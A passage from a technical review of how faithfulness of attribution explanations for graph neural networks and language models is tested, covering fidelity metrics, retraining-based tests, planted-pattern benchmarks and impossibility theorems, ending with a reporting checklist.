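where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that goes from 0.9 to 0.4 gets a corrected score of 0.45, while one that goes from 0.80 to 0.78 keeps 0.784 and now ranks higher. In all 16 combinations of four networks and four datasets, the correction improved agreement with the labelled explanations, by up to 3.9 points, and it added only 4% to 6% to the computation. These gains are in plausibility. The results for faithfulness, measured by keeping only the explanation, were mixed.

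The strength of the size penalty affects both kinds of failure. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that a weak penalty leaves irrelevant edges in the explanation, and that these edges differ between networks trained from different random starting values. Combining the explanations of several networks helps, but using five networks takes about five times as much computation.

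A strong penalty removes redundant edges, but it can also make the network more likely to use a code and destabilise the scores of important edges. When Tai and colleagues increased the penalty on SMGNN in a task with planted patterns, the scores of important edges began to depend more on their surroundings. Accuracy fell from 95–97% to 81% at the strongest setting, so a developer could tell that something was wrong. Accuracy can't be relied on to reveal a code, because a network that uses one can still predict perfectly.

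## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A network can be accurate even when its explanations are wrong, so researchers test an explanation by changing the input and measuring how the output responds. For text, the two standard measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For an input $x$ with highlighted words $R$ and predicted class $y$, they are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid R)$$

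Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability after deleting the highlighted words, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the fall after deleting everything else, and it should be small. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being negative. The probability falls to 0.50 without the words "dull" and "lifeless", and to 0.90 with only those two words. An explanation that highlights them has a comprehensiveness of 0.45 and a sufficiency of 0.05.

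The equivalent measures for graphs are Fid+ and Fid−, short for fidelity. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, average them over $N$ graphs $G_i$ with explanatory subgraphs $R_i$:

$$\text{Fid}^{+} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| p(y_i \mid G_i) - p(y_i \mid G_i \setminus R_i) \big|, \qquad \text{Fid}^{-} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| p(y_i \mid G_i) - p(y_i \mid R_i) \big|$$

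Fid+ uses absolute values, so a rise in probability counts as much as a fall. If a bank's GNN flags a customer for fraud, deleting a contact that lowered the predicted probability of fraud makes that probability rise. The contact therefore gets a positive Fid+, as if it had supported the alert.

The size of the explanation affects all these measures. *BAGEL* (2022) points out that the full input also counts as a faithful explanation, so a good sufficiency score means little unless the explanation is small.

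### Missing evidence or an unfamiliar input

Deleting words or edges can change the output because the model relied on them, or because the damaged input is so unlike the training data that the output is unreliable. The formulas above can't distinguish between these two causes.

Amara and colleagues demonstrated the problem on synthetic graphs that contained either a house pattern or a grid pattern. They deleted the pattern's edges first, deleted them last, or deleted all edges in random order. The GNN's accuracy fell with all three orders, although deleting the irrelevant edges first should have left it unchanged until only the pattern remained.

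Sufficiency scores were no more reliable. On graphs made from images of digits, the deliberately reversed ranking scored best, and on another dataset a random ranking did. When the researchers reduced toxic molecules to the fragments that make them toxic, the GNN classified the fragments as non-toxic, and its internal vectors for them resembled those of non-toxic molecules. Deleting edges instead of setting their weights to zero also changed which methods ranked in the top three on five of six datasets.

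### Retraining on reduced inputs

One remedy is to make the reduced inputs familiar. ROAR, a 2018 test for image classifiers, removes the features that an attribution method ranks highest from every image, retrains the classifier on the reduced images and measures how far its accuracy falls. GInX-Eval adapts the idea to graphs. It deletes a share $t$ of the edges, starting with the highest-ranked, and trains the existing GNN further on the reduced graphs. It then computes

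$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{accuracy after deleting the top share } t$$

A high score means that the GNN could not recover its accuracy without those edges. In the test with houses and grids, further training removed the false alarm. Accuracy then fell sharply when the pattern's edges were removed first and stayed constant when the irrelevant edges were removed first.

The test requires a lot of computation. Amara and colleagues used nine values of $t$ and compared 12 explanation methods, which takes 108 rounds of training for each GNN and dataset. The test also needs an explanation for every training graph. At SubgraphX's earlier average of 78 seconds per molecule, explaining 4,000 molecules would take more than three and a half days. Amara and colleagues recommend the procedure for validating other tests, not for routine use.

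A deeper problem with retraining is that the score depends on the data as much as on the model. Suppose that every toxic molecule in a dataset contains both an NO₂ group and a certain ring, no other molecule contains either, and the GNN relies only on the NO₂ group. A faithful explanation highlights only the NO₂ group. But when that group is removed, the GNN learns to use the ring during retraining, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful explanation gets a poor score. An explanation that highlights both would score well, even though the original GNN did not use the ring.

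The main result of Amara and colleagues is that integrated gradients, Grad-CAM (another gradient method) and leave-one-out did no better than choosing edges at random. But on every dataset except one, deleting random edges lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the known explanation did, so failing to beat random edges there is weak evidence against a method. A possible reason is that a graph can contain several copies of a pattern, and scattered deletions can damage all of them. After the researchers deleted half the edges of mutagenic molecules at random, the retrained GNN was still 85% accurate.

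In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) train new GNNs to focus on the nodes that an explanation highlights, then measure whether this improves accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of graph. The score is meant to show whether an explanation found the true causes of the label. If the original GNN relied on a shortcut, an explanation that correctly exposed the shortcut would therefore score badly.

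### Removing only a random part

Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to remove less of the input so that it stays closer to the training data. *Robust fidelity* deletes a random subset of edges many times and averages the change in output. RFid+ deletes edges from the explanation, and RFid− deletes them from the rest of the graph. EST, the test for self-explaining GNNs, also deletes random parts outside the explanation, but uses the largest change instead of the average.

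The result depends on how much the test deletes. For a classifier that outputs 1 if a ring of three bonds is complete and 0 otherwise, the ring has a Fid+ of 1. If RFid+ deletes each bond with a probability of 0.2, the ring breaks in 49% of trials ($1 - 0.8^3$), so its RFid+ is 0.49. Milder deletion is also worse at detecting redundant evidence. If either of two edges is enough for the prediction, RFid+ deletes both in only 4% of trials.

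*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) proves that neither Fid+ nor RFid+ penalises irrelevant edges in an explanation. Suppose one explanation consists of the only edge that matters, and another contains the same edge and nine irrelevant ones. Fid+ deletes the important edge in both cases, and RFid+ deletes it with the same probability in both, so each metric gives both explanations the same score.

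Their remedy is to delete a fixed number of edges from the explanation. If the test deletes one edge, it always removes the important edge from the first explanation but does so only a tenth of the time from the second. They tried this on GSAT's explanations for a synthetic dataset. When they enlarged the explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, RFid+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21, as if the explanations had improved, while their own measure fell from 54 to 34.

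*BAGEL* uses another version of random removal, which keeps the features in the explanation and averages the result over many random values for the rest. This avoids relying on a single arbitrary baseline, but the random values can combine into unrealistic inputs.

### How high scores can inflate a test result

For text, Zhao and Shan proposed two measures in 2024, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness, that use the attribution scores as probabilities. Every token's score $s_i$ must lie between 0 and 1. Soft-NS keeps each token with probability $s_i$ and replaces its embedding with zeros otherwise. Soft-NC does the opposite and keeps it with probability $1 - s_i$. Let $D(s)$ be the distance between the original next-token distribution and the one after keeping tokens with probabilities $s$, and let $D_0$ be the distance after replacing every token. Then

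$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max\big(0, \, D_0 - D(s)\big)}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D(1 - s)}{D_0}$$

Higher scores are better on both measures. Neither measure needs a cut-off between important and unimportant words, but all-zero embeddings are still unlike anything in ordinary text.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that the measures favour methods that give high scores to everything. Suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. Both rank the words the same way, but Soft-NS keeps an average of 1.2 words for the first method and 3 for the second. If each kept word restores a quarter of the original output, the first method scores 0.30 and the second 0.75.

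They correct this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same number of words on average. Raising the second method's scores to the power of about 4.6 turns them into 0.62, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.19, which also add up to 1.2. The words stay in the same order, and both methods now score 0.30. If only the top word mattered, the corrected test would favour the first method, by 0.90 to 0.62, because it singles that word out more clearly.

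The bias was large in practice. The table shows the original Soft-NS scores for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on film reviews. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

| Method | Average words kept | Original Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
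| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second, but under the corrected measure they came last on average for both the Llama model and a Mistral model. No method dominated on sufficiency. For one of the models, seven of the nine methods averaged between 0.487 and 0.505. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half the words.

Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models. On one of them, value zeroing, attention and one of the gradient methods would all have scored higher than Grad-ELLM if the average had excluded BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions with unusually high scores.

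The correction also requires more computation. Huang and Chan tested 19 proportions of kept words with 15 random draws each, or 285 altered inputs for each measure, method and predicted token.

### Training the model on incomplete inputs

The off-distribution problem largely disappears if the model's original training included inputs with missing parts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use this approach in Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. During training, the model learns to reconstruct words that have been randomly replaced with a mask token. Leave-one-out can then use the mask token as the baseline, because the model has learned to treat it as a missing word.

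They divide faithfulness into two conditions. *Validity* requires that training covered the kind of altered input used in the test. *Agreement* requires that the scores predict the effect of a change to within a stated tolerance $\xi$:

$$\big| \Delta_{\text{observed}} - \Delta_{\text{predicted}} \big| \leq \xi$$

The linear datamodeling score measures a looser form of agreement, because it compares only the order of the effects.

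Masking during training satisfies validity but does not guarantee agreement. In the earlier example of "not good", each leave-one-out score exactly predicts the effect of removing that word alone, but the sum of the scores does not predict the effect of removing both. Training on masked text would not correct this error because it comes from the interaction between the words.

This remedy must be in place before anyone needs an explanation, so it doesn't help a user who already has a conventional model. Its effect on performance is hard to isolate. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models, but those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, and Steerling-8B also includes a layer of human-readable concepts. Training an existing model further on masked inputs takes less computing power, but the test then measures what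 the newly trained model relies on, as in the recommendation benchmark by Pandey and colleagues.

### Tests with planted answers

Researchers can also test an explanation without deleting anything, by planting evidence in the data and checking whether the explanation includes it. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) measures the overlap between the explanation and the planted evidence with the *Jaccard index*, the number of parts in both divided by the number in at least one. If several answers are valid, the paper uses the one that best matches the explanation.

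Faber and colleagues described several pitfalls of such tests in 2021, in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, including these:

- The model may not use the planted evidence. Another pattern in the data may predict the label equally well, or the model may be too inaccurate to have learned the planted one.
- The model may use only part of the evidence. Many tests plant five-node "houses", each a square with a triangle on top. According to *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021), the square or triangle alone gives the correct prediction in nearly all cases. If a GNN looks only for triangles, a perfectly faithful explanation has a Jaccard index of 3/5.
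- A trivial rule may find the evidence. If eight of the ten edges around a node belong to the planted pattern, random selection is right 80% of the time.

Careful design reduces these risks. In the infection task described earlier, if only one shortest path leads to the nearest infected node, an accurate GNN has few ways to find the answer without using that path. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* includes an infection benchmark.

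Agarwal and colleagues built ShapeGGen, a generator that aims to avoid such pitfalls. In their tests of eight explanation methods, SubgraphX did best on average, followed by gradient-based methods. They also measured sufficiency by keeping only the top 25% of each graph's parts. By this measure, explanations were about 60% less unfaithful when the planted pattern was a triangle than when it was a house. Most real evidence is probably larger than a triangle, so tests with small patterns may make the methods look better than they are. Part of the difference may come from the 25% limit, which is more likely to cut off a larger pattern.

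Planting a known pattern in the data tests an explanation best when the researcher also confirms that the model relies on that pattern, for instance by replacing it with another realistic one. Even then, an attribution method that succeeds on synthetic graphs may fail on molecules or bank transfers.

### Why two faithfulness scores can conflict

Azzolin and colleagues express most graph measures in a common form. For sufficiency, it is

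$$\text{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R} \big[ d\big( f(G), f(G') \big) \big]$$

Here $p_R$ determines which altered graphs $G'$ the test uses, and $d$ measures the change in output. Every $G'$ contains the explanation $R$. The test for necessity has the same form, but it alters the explanation and keeps the rest of the graph. Fid−, robust fidelity and several other measures differ only in their choices of $p_R$ and $d$.

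They prove that, for some GNNs and graphs, changing $p_R$ can move an explanation's score by as much as the scale allows, so these measures are not interchangeable. In the earlier task of comparing red and blue nodes, suppose an explanation highlights one of five red nodes in a graph with three blue ones. The explanation looks perfectly sufficient if the test deletes all the other nodes, but fails completely if the test deletes only the other four red ones.

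In an experiment with three self-explaining GNNs and four choices of $p_R$, the sufficiency of one network, CIGA, ranged from 65 to 86, and its rank from last to first. The scores varied by up to nine points between training runs, so the rankings are weaker evidence than the proof. Azzolin and colleagues warn that a bank could choose a favourable test to certify its explanations and withhold the details.

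The proof shows only that measures can conflict. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) reports that, on three datasets, a combined score for necessity and sufficiency correlated strongly with agreement with the known answer. On similar data, such a score may be good enough for choosing between methods, but not for certifying a single explanation.

An explanation can also get a perfect score for faithfulness and still be useless. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation *strictly faithful* if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. In some GNNs, any change to a node's neighbourhood alters the output at least slightly, so the only strictly faithful explanation is the entire neighbourhood, which doesn't show which parts mattered most. A useful test therefore has to ignore changes in the output below some chosen threshold.

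### Disagreement between methods

Comparing several attribution methods does not replace a test of faithfulness, because the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Chaszczewicz also points out that judging a method by its agreement with others assumes that one of them is nearly perfect.

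Two methods can disagree without either having failed, because they may measure different things. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value gave opposite signs to "good" in "not good", and both calculations were correct. Agreement doesn't prove faithfulness, since two methods with the same unsuitable baseline can make the same mistake.

Results from different benchmarks also conflict. Gradient-based methods did well in the tests by Agarwal and colleagues but badly in those by Amara and colleagues. The choice of GNN may be one reason. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier comparisons for testing only one or a few GNN designs, and compare 12 explanation methods on eight.

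Retraining a model can also change its explanations. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A version of the core argument has been checked in the proof-checking language Lean. Suppose a bank has two records of each applicant's income, one from the employer and one from the tax office. One trained model may rely more on the first record, and an equally accurate one on the second. A ranking that puts the same record first for both models is wrong for one of them. The only way to keep the ranking the same without misrepresenting either model is to declare the two records tied, which leaves the ranking incomplete.

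Stability across models is not essential when explaining a single decision by a single model. It matters if, for example, a bank retrains its model every month, because the stated reasons for rejecting an applicant could then change even though the decision and the applicant's records stay the same.

### When scores do no better than guessing

A correctly computed score can still fail to answer the user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine questions about nearby changes, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chances. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies both completeness and *linearity*. Completeness, as in integrated gradients, means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature,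 each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. The theorem considers a user who sees only the scores and has to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near the input, such as rising or falling with income. Let *specificity* be the lowest probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, over all models that show it, and *sensitivity* the same for the second. Then

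$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

If a model $f$ has only one feature, income $x$, with a baseline of 0, then completeness alone fixes the attribution score for an applicant with $x = 1$ at $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Model | Score for income | Effect of a slightly higher income |
|---|---|---|
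| $x$ | 1 | output rises |
| $4x - 3x^2$ | 1 | output falls |
| $5x - 5x^2$ | 0 | output falls |

The first two models give income the same score but respond to a raise in opposite ways. The third gives income a score of zero, although a small change in income would have a large effect. The score reflects the model's behavior over the whole distance from the baseline to the applicant, while the applicant wants to know what happens just beyond their current income. The gradient at $x = 1$ gives the right direction in all three cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect whether a feature matters for sufficiently small changes, but gradients can also fail for larger changes.

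The theorem assumes that the model could have taken many different shapes, as neural networks can, and that the baseline lies partly outside the range of changes in question. It also assumes that the features have continuous values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a feature that records only whether a word is present has two.

The theorem concerns the worst case, since it requires the user to be right about every possible model. Two further results suggest that the problem also affects ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of curves, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on eight datasets of tables and images and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. Shapley values and integrated gradients predicted the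 direction of the effect, and whether the feature mattered, little better than guessing. Gradients and LIME did better on some of the tables, but no method beat guessing on images.

The theorem shows that completeness and linearity don't help with certain questions. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy both properties, and their scores still correctly divide the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Sarpong and Commey are therefore wrong to describe the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

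Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that mistakenly treated Shapley values near zero as proof that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment. They recommend stating the exact question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, to find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, a bank can raise the income in steps, keep everything else the same and record the model's decision each time.

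### What a report of an attribution should state

Sarpong and Commey argue that a heatmap has meaning only together with the assumptions behind it. They list five choices to report: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, how the method alters the input, and how it passes scores through the network. Not every method involves all five. The tests in this section add several more, so a report should state:

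1. The target, including the exact class or answer and any alternative that the method compares it with.
2. The units that receive scores, and how the method combines smaller units such as tokens into words.
3. The baseline or replacement value, and whether the model's training included inputs like the altered ones.
4. The method and its settings, such as the number of steps or samples, the size penalty and the random seed, along with how much the scores change when someone repeats the calculation.
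5. The size of the explanation, the signs of the scores, and whether they add up to the change in output.
6. The faithfulness test, including what it deletes, how much, what it puts in place of the deleted parts, and how it measures the change in output.
7. The result of the same test for random explanations of equal size, on the same model and similar inputs. Results should be separate for each class, because a replacement value can resemble one class more than another.
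8. The result with a second reasonable baseline or replacement value, even if it contradicts the first.
9. The specific claim that the explanation supports, such as "the model would have approved this applicant with a higher income", and the result of testing that claim directly on the model.
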